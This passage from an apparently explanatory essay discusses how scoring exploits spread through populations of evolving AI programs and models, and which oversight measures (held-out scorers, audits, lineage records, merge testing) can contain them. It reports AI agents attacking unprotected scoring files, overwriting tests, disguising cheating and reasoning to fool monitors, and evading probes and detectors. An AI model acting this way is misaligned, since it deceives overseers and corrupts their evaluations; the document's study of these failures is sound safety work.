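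Averaging also reduces diversity. Replacing each member of a large population with the average of two randomly chosen members halves the variance of each weight, so about 3% of the variance remains after five rounds. If each new model instead inherited each weight from one parent or the other, the variance would, on average, stay the same. In an experiment that evolved small networks to recognize handwritten digits, Abrantes and colleagues found that an ordinary genetic algorithm lost diversity faster when it merged models than when it did not. Merging helped early on, but the algorithm then settled on a worse solution than it found without merging.

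With some methods, the merged model comes closer to inheriting whole genes. Abrantes and colleagues split the list of weights at a random point and mix the parents in opposite proportions on either side. At the extreme, the child takes all the weights before that point from one parent and all those after it from the other, much as chromosomes exchange segments. TIES chooses separately for each weight, and Akiba and colleagues' layer paths copy entire layers unchanged.

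But a layer or a single weight does not produce a particular behavior on its own, because each layer depends on the output of the layers before it. When Akiba and colleagues removed the scaling that adapted each layer's input to its new position, performance fell by more than 20%. The collapse of harm grading shows the same dependence at a smaller scale. Attention heads select which earlier words a model draws on, and Choudhary and colleagues identified 76 that the grading parent needed. Between 49% and 65% of these heads were still important in the merged models, but their altered weights no longer produced correct grades.

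Merging is less reliable than sexual recombination at separating a harmful trait from a useful one. A search over merge recipes can help if the two traits depend on different layers and the harmful one lowers the score, because the search can then mix the parents in different proportions in those layers. If the harmful trait is a scoring exploit, the search will favor recipes that keep it. Program search is closer to sexual recombination, since a language model can move one routine into another program without the rest of the original program.

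## Overseeing exchange between subpopulations

Exchange copies both real improvements and traits that merely exploit the scoring method. An overseer who wants only the improvements can inspect what moves between subpopulations, limit it, or keep a way to undo it. The table lists seven such measures. Engineers have tried only some of them in AI systems, and mostly for other purposes.

| Measure | Finding behind it | Tested in AI systems? |
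|---|---|---|
| Test migrants on an unfamiliar scorer | Many exploits fool only some scorers | Held-out tests yes, tests at migration no |
| Allow only one-way or partial transfer | Blocking some hyperparameters improved population-based training | Yes, but not against exploits |
| Audit faster than takeover | A lasting lead fills a small pool in a few steps | No |
| Inspect the main exporter most closely | In theory, traits favored there can spread where selection opposes them | No |
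| Keep an unconnected subpopulation and saved copies | Hitchhiking can leave no member without a trait | Not as a safeguard |
| Record lineages | Copies inherit their parents' traits | In part |
| Test merged models as well as their parents | Merging can weaken or remove safety skills | Yes |

None of these works if members can rewrite the code that scores them. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved agent harnesses, which are the prompts, tools and control code that turn a language model into an agent. When they deliberately removed the protection from the scoring files, the agent immediately targeted the main one, and the run reported 100% on every measure. In their normal setup, each evaluation runs in a container without network access, and the system restores the scoring files after every edit to a harness.

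### Testing migrants on an unfamiliar scorer

An exploit often depends on a flaw in one scorer, so a program whose score falls sharply under another scorer may be an exploit. Before a program leaves its subpopulation, the system could test it with a scorer that the subpopulation has never used. In the 50-point problem, that scorer might check a different selection of points for triangles.

A low score alone proves little, because the second scorer may simply be stricter. It helps to compare the migrant with an ancestor from before its latest improvement. Yu and colleagues use a measure of this kind to confirm that an edit is overfitted:

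gap = (gain on the tasks used in the search) − (gain on held-out tasks).

If an edit raises the score from 40 to 60 on familiar tasks but only from 35 to 36 on unfamiliar ones, the gap between the two gains is 19 points. An edit that adds ten points on both has a gap of zero.

Large gaps between scores on the search tasks and scores on unfamiliar tasks are common. Yu and colleagues evolved harnesses on 30 programming tasks that required working code with no security holes, then tested them on 30 tasks with unfamiliar kinds of bug. Harnesses evolved with the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 20 points for security on the first set and nothing on the second. Several of them assumed that every task had the same kind of bug, and one treated every bug as a read from outside the memory set aside for the data. The researchers' own method gained 36.6 points on the first set and 20 on the second. In one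 variant of their search, a harness scored 100% for both function and security on the search tasks, yet the code it wrote was insecure. Yu and colleagues ran the tests on unfamiliar tasks after the search had finished, so the results show that such tasks can reveal overfitting, but not that testing harnesses when they migrate would stop it from spreading.

The measure requires building a second scorer and running one extra evaluation per migrant. It also needs enough tasks to keep chance differences between scores small. For programs that solve about half of the tasks they attempt, scores from two separate sets of 30 pass-or-fail tasks differ by 25 percentage points or more about one time in 20 by chance. With 500 tasks in each set, a difference of six points or more is about as rare.

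A sharp drop is a reason to inspect a program but doesn't prove an exploit, since a legitimate specialist will also do worse outside its specialty. An exploit that works on both scorers causes no drop, as with the program that changed what the "length" of a list meant. Other checks can help. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, combines held-out tests with language-model judges, detection of edits to test files, and human review. The best automated method depends on whether the aim is to limit the damage or to find every case.

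### Sending less

One-way transfer lets trusted subpopulations send members to experimental ones but not the reverse. Partial transfer lets only some parts of a member pass between subpopulations. Multiple-Frequencies PBT combines the two, and its asymmetric rule did better than both unrestricted migration and isolation.

Yu and colleagues tested another form of partial transfer. Their system stores a harness's general components separately from those specific to one benchmark, and transfers only the general ones to a new benchmark. Harnesses transferred this way produced working, secure code on 57.1% of tasks in one direction and 70.0% in the other, compared with 42.9% and 46.7% for unevolved harnesses. A rival method that transferred the whole harness did worse than the unevolved harnesses in both directions, at 39.3% and 36.7%. The two methods also search differently, so partial transfer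 may not explain the whole difference between them.

One-way transfer prevents other groups from receiving anything useful that the experimental groups discover. Partial transfer fails when the unwanted trait is in the part that is transferred, such as an exploit in weights that groups exchange freely.

### How often to audit, and how many members

An audit has to catch a trait while some members still lack it. The interval between audits, plus the time needed to trace the trait and act, should therefore be shorter than the takeover time. In the earlier example of 32 members, that total should be less than six steps for a single pool, 14 for four fully connected subpopulations and 34 for a one-way ring.

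Acting on a problem can take longer than any other step in oversight. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case, in which ChatGPT increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. Staff measured the habit in November 2025, when it did not look alarming. They later traced it to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality and removed that reward. GPT-5.5 was already in training when they found the cause, and it showed the same habit.

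If a share *p* of a large population carries a trait, auditors who check *n* members at random have a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of seeing no carrier. When 10% of members carry the trait, checking 29 is enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one carrier, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047.

This assumes that the audit recognizes every carrier it examines. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means very different things for a test that catches 60% of faults and one that catches 99%. It proposes planting known faults to measure what share the test catches. An audit that recognizes a share *c* of the carriers it examines is equivalent to a perfect audit of a population in which only a share *cp* has the trait.

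| Share of members with the trait | Sample needed if the audit catches every carrier | Sample needed if it catches 60% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5 | 9 |
| 10% | 29 | 49 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |

Small populations need smaller samples. If three of 32 members carry a trait, 20 random checks give a 95% chance of finding a carrier, although checking all 32 takes little more work and also catches a trait with a single carrier. In a divided population, it matters where the sample comes from. If every member of one of ten subpopulations has a trait and no one else does, checking one member from each subpopulation is certain to find a carrier, while checking any number from a single subpopulation will probably miss it. If the trait is spread evenly across the subpopulations, auditors need the full 29 random checks for a 95% chance of finding a carrier.

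When auditors cannot check every subpopulation, theory suggests concentrating on the one that exports the most, because a trait favored there has the best chance of spreading. The number of a subpopulation's migrants' descendants that survive elsewhere is a more useful measure of export than the number of migrants it sends. A system that already records migrations can produce this count with little extra work. This approach fails if an exploit arises in a subpopulation that exports little and reaches the main exporter between audits, so the others still need some checks.

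OpenAI's case has a similar pattern, though it involved one model rather than a population. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. During training, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion with and without that personality. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's outputs as training data reinforced it. A small, specialized source of training signal can therefore have a disproportionately large effect, especially if later training reuses its outputs.

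### Keeping a way back

Once an unwanted trait has reached every member, the population has no members without it left to copy. A subpopulation that receives no migrants can serve as a reserve of such members. One such subpopulation is not enough to show whether a trait spread or arose repeatedly. Several would allow a usable comparison, but they would take computing power that the connected search could have used. They would not protect against a trait that comes from something all the groups share, such as the language model that writes their programs.

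Saving copies of the whole population takes fewer resources, at least for programs. Copies of neural networks take more space, about 256 gigabytes per saved population for 32 models with 4 billion weights stored at two bytes per weight. They are also more necessary, because engineers can reverse a change to a prompt or program but cannot precisely undo a change to a model's weights, as Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*. A saved copy helps only if it predates the trait, and the restored population may find the exploit again if the scorer still has the same flaw.

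Lineage records allow a more selective repair. The system stores each member's parents, the subpopulation it came from, and any programs the language model saw when writing it. When auditors confirm an exploit in a member, they trace its ancestry back to the first carrier, test all of that carrier's descendants, and remove those that still have the exploit. AlphaEvolve's interface, which Bäuerle and colleagues describe, already displays programs as a family tree. The records take little storage, but the system must keep a migrant's history when it arrives, which *CodeEvolve* does not do.

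Removing carriers works best early. Once a trait has taken over, every member may descend from its first carrier, so removing carriers could leave no members, and only a saved copy would help. In the family trees that Jaderberg and colleagues drew, every surviving network descended from a single ancestor. Lineage records also miss traits that the language model reinvents. A search for the trait itself can catch those if it is broad enough. For example, OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training data for goblins and gremlins, and further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

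Blocking flagged members from becoming parents stops their lineages before they grow. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a program search in which a separate agent reads the code of each program that passes evaluation and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Flagged programs cannot become parents. Vesper is the closest existing system to an audit of exchange, but using the audit to decide which programs get copied creates another problem.

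### Testing merged models

A merged model can be unsafe even if its parents pass safety tests. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that someone can deliberately build models that pass safety checks separately but, once merged, give harmful answers in up to 85.4% of cases.

Ordinary merges also vary in how they affect safety. In *LED-Merging* (2025), a Llama 2 model tuned for safety gave harmful answers to 28.25% of test attacks. Merging it with other specialized models by task arithmetic raised this rate to 35%, while the paper's own method lowered it to 4%. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned models back toward their base models. Scores on a test of toxic language worsened as the base model's share grew, but scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model alone.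 That is plausible for a model and its own base, but it doesn't show that merging two parents with different training is safe.

Testing all 1,000 candidates in a merging search would take a lot of compute, so an overseer could test only those that will become parents of later merges or be used outside the search. The tests should cover every safety skill that either parent had, because Choudhary and colleagues found that a merge can keep one skill and lose another.

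### Can rare exchange keep a trait local?

Gene drives show when limited migration can contain a spreading trait. A gene drive is engineered DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so a carrier passes it to nearly all its offspring instead of half. It can therefore spread even if it harms its carriers. Researchers hope to use drives against invasive rodents and mosquitoes that carry malaria, and need to know whether a drive released on an island would stay there.

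Greenbaum, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Designing gene drives to limit spillover to non-target populations*, modeled two large populations that exchange a share *m* of their members each generation. Take a drive that always copies itself and lowers a carrier's fitness by *s*. While the drive is rare, almost every carrier mates with a non-carrier. Copying doubles the number of drive genes and selection leaves 1 − *s* of them, so their number changes by a factor of 2(1 − *s*). If *s* is above 0.5, the drive shrinks. Once it is common, it converts ordinary genes faster than selection can favor them, and it takes over. In a single population, the model's equations put the dividing line at a frequency of

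2 − 1/s,

or about 61% when *s* is 0.72.

Such a drive can stay common in one population and rare in the other only below a critical migration rate, where too few migrants arrive to raise it past the threshold at which it spreads. In one example, where the drive copied itself 80% of the time and reduced the fitness of carriers with two copies by 60%, the critical rate was about 2.3% per generation. The highest critical rate for any design was about 11%. Close to the critical rate, the drive could reach a frequency of up to 28% in the population it was not meant for.

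Other gene drive designs stay confined at different migration rates. In *Harnessing Wolbachia cytoplasmic incompatibility alleles for confined gene drive*, the drive stays rare in the neighboring population when migration is below about 6%. In *Tethered homing gene drives*, a version that reduces fitness only slightly stays local only below 1% migration, while versions that reduce fitness more stay local at higher rates. In *Split versions of Cleave and Rescue selfish genetic elements*, a population with 0.1% migration behaves as if it were isolated.

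Containment fails in several situations:

- *The trait has no threshold.* A drive that always copies itself and costs less than half of fitness grows even when rare, so a single migrant may be enough. *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines*, a review for the European Food Safety Authority, gives the same warning about drives that can spread from very few individuals. A beneficial drive should take over every connected population.
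- *Migration rises above the limit.* Cheaper drives then take over both populations, and costlier ones disappear from both. Greenbaum and colleagues therefore recommend a slightly higher cost than the one that tolerates the most migration.
- *Chance intervenes.* With an effective population of 100, the drive had less than a 5% chance of escaping its contained state within 100 generations, except near the limit. Smaller populations are less secure, and a sudden outside disturbance can also end containment.

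Making migration unequal in the two directions does not relax the limit, since the higher of the two rates roughly determines it.

Most scoring exploits resemble beneficial drives. If every subpopulation uses the same flawed scorer, the first migrant can start a takeover, and rarer exchange only delays it. An exploit would have a threshold if it raised scores only when common. For example, a scorer that rewards agreement with the majority of a subpopulation would penalize a shared wrong answer until most members gave it, so rare exchange might keep that answer local. An exploit can also stay rare in subpopulations whose scorers penalize it, because selection removes it as migrants bring it in (migration-selection balance). These are inferences from biology, and the numerical limits do not carry over. One migrant is 12.5% of a subpopulation of eight, and chance matters far more in a group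 that small than in a subpopulation of 100.

### When the audit becomes part of the score

If audit results decide which members get copied, passing the audit becomes part of the score. Selection then favors honest members, but it also favors exploits that the audit misses. Suppose the audit catches one form of exploit 90% of the time and another form 10% of the time, and only 1% of exploits start in the second form. If each audit removes whatever it catches, the second form makes up 8% of the remaining exploits after one audit, 45% after two and 88% after three. Fewer exploits remain in total, but they can multiply again when the members that carry them are copied.

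Medicine has produced this effect by accident. Most rapid tests for the deadliest malaria parasite detect a protein called HRP2, which the parasite can live without. Patients who test negative usually go untreated, so parasites that lack the gene survive and spread. *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, a survey of 12,572 people, estimated that the tests would miss 9.7% of cases for this reason. Surveys have found such parasites in 40 of 47 countries, according to *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2*, and three countries have switched tests. The drawback of switching is that the alternatives are generally less sensitive, as *Modelling the epidemiology of malaria and spread of HRP2-negative Plasmodium falciparum* explains. In the model in *Modelling the drivers of the spread of Plasmodium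 falciparum hrp2 gene deletions* (Watson, Slater and colleagues, 2017), selection for these parasites was strongest where malaria was rare and many people sought treatment.

A chlamydia variant in Sweden shows how exchange adds to the problem. According to *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test*, the variant lacked the stretch of DNA that two common tests target, and it reached up to 64% of cases in some areas where it could spread undetected. Doctors discovered it only after an unexplained 25% fall in recorded cases in one region. *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) reports that by 2008 it was common across the country, whichever test an area used. A variant selected because some tests missed it had thus spread to areas where it had no such advantage. In a population of AI systems,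 a sudden fall in the number of flagged members could likewise mean that the audit has stopped working.

Experiments on language models show the same effect. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites two 2025 studies. In one, penalties based on a model's written reasoning led it to disguise that reasoning. In the other, models learned to change their internal activity to avoid a probe, a small classifier that reads that activity.

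Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on coding problems where it could earn full marks by overwriting the tests. A larger model judged the answers, and training penalized those it flagged. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat. Its cheating answers also changed in ways that made the judge more likely to accept them. For example, 29% of them included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in runs without the judge. The judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34%. Keeping a second judge out of training therefore does not guarantee that it will stay reliable.

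Monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted which ones would work. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and erred at random did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A real monitor repeats the same mistakes, so a model can learn their pattern, which it can't do when errors are random.

Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them, which is close to Vesper's rule for parents. When a probe did the flagging, this stopped the model from changing its internal activity to avoid detection, but some runs still learned cheats that the probe had misjudged from the start. When a language model did the flagging, dropping answers brought no benefit. Training against a monitor did work in a task where the model wrote biographies, where a stronger judge with a lower threshold for flagging, along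 with easier problems, completely suppressed the invention of facts.

All these experiments trained single models. Selection in a population gives each member less detailed feedback than training does, which might slow evasion, but no experiment has measured this. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) compares reward hacking through weights, selection and prompts. Wahi argues that we cannot rank the three by vulnerability using only how far each moves a system from its starting point, because vulnerability also depends on where the scorer's flaws lie.

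Eicher simulated a population of models under changing tests. Redesigning the tests to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' average true value when done alone. Improving the evaluator's ability to tell good beliefs from bad ones reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both changes with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value without a significant loss in test scores. However, the simulation assumes that the evaluator improves, and achieving that is the hard part in practice.

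### Keeping some tests out of selection

The usual reply to this objection is to reserve some tests and never use them to decide which models get copied. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* supports this with an example. Suppose 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its designers intend. On a given test, 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass, but a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass.

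If training penalizes failure, misaligned models will probably make that small change, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. Suppose instead that engineers run the test only at the end, discard any model that fails and start again with another method. Of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. The chance is higher because discarding failures does not teach the next model how to pass. But this approach is expensive, because only 18% of models pass and engineers would need between five and six full runs on average.

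The benefit depends on how common aligned models are and how much more likely they are to pass. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass, the chance that a passing model is aligned rises only to 2%. An equally good second test with independent errors would raise a 50% chance to 90%, but the judges in Wong and colleagues' experiment did not fail independently. The methods may also succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps little.

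*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* disputes that reserving a test is always better. The odds that a passing model is aligned are

(odds before the test) × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

Training on the test usually makes it worse at detecting misaligned models, but may raise the share of models that are aligned. If training on the test raised that share from 10% to 60% and made the test useless, 60% of the models that passed would be aligned, compared with 50% if the test were held back. An organization that can do only one training run may also gain more by training on the test than by reserving it. The choice depends on how easily a model can fake the particular test, and neither essay reports an experiment.

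Overseers can use an audit to reject members of a population at every step or to reject a whole run once. Screening migrants is closer to the first, because it repeatedly selects for members that pass the audit. Overseers should therefore expect the screen to become less effective, and should check it during the run with planted exploits. Yu and colleagues designed such a check for a language-model judge, planting 11 kinds of overfitting along with four edits that look suspicious but are sound. The judge does not see the failures that prompted an edit, because almost any edit looks reasonable beside a failure it fixes. A check of this kind tests only for exploits that someone has already thought of.

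Developers can then use reserved tests to decide whether to stop a run or release its result. *Evo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models improve agent harnesses, starts its held-out evaluation only after freezing the chosen harness, and does not feed the results back into the search. This separation weakens if engineers study each failure, adjust the system and try again, because their choices also select for passing the reserved tests. *Evo-Bench* also gives zero to any attempt in which it detects a model looking up benchmark answers, but one model, MiniMax M3, showed behavior that evaded the benchmark's detector.

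### What restricting exchange costs the search

Results from Yu and colleagues give a rough measure of how much separation can hurt a search. They evolved one harness for function and another for security, then combined the two. The combined harness produced working, secure code on 53.3% of the search tasks, compared with 76.7% for their joint search and 46.7% for the unevolved harness. Separation may explain only part of the loss, since each harness also evolved under a narrower score.

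Slowing exchange does less harm than ending it, and how much less depends on the search. Doubling the migration interval in the one-way ring of 32 members lengthens takeover from 34 steps to 64. That delay is serious if improvements arrive every few steps and minor if they take thousands of steps to find. Some restrictions do no harm or even help, as the asymmetric rule did in population-based training and the ring did on problems where full connection spreads a wrong choice.

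Inspecting migrants can preserve most of the benefit of exchange. Suppose each of ten subpopulations scores one new program per step and sends one migrant every ten steps. The system then scores ten new programs for every migrant, so an inspection that takes as much compute as scoring adds 10% to the total. Rarer exchange would reduce this overhead and also help the inspection stay effective for longer, because each round of migration favors programs that pass it. Over 1,000 steps, migration every ten steps creates 100 rounds of this selection, while migration every 100 steps creates ten.
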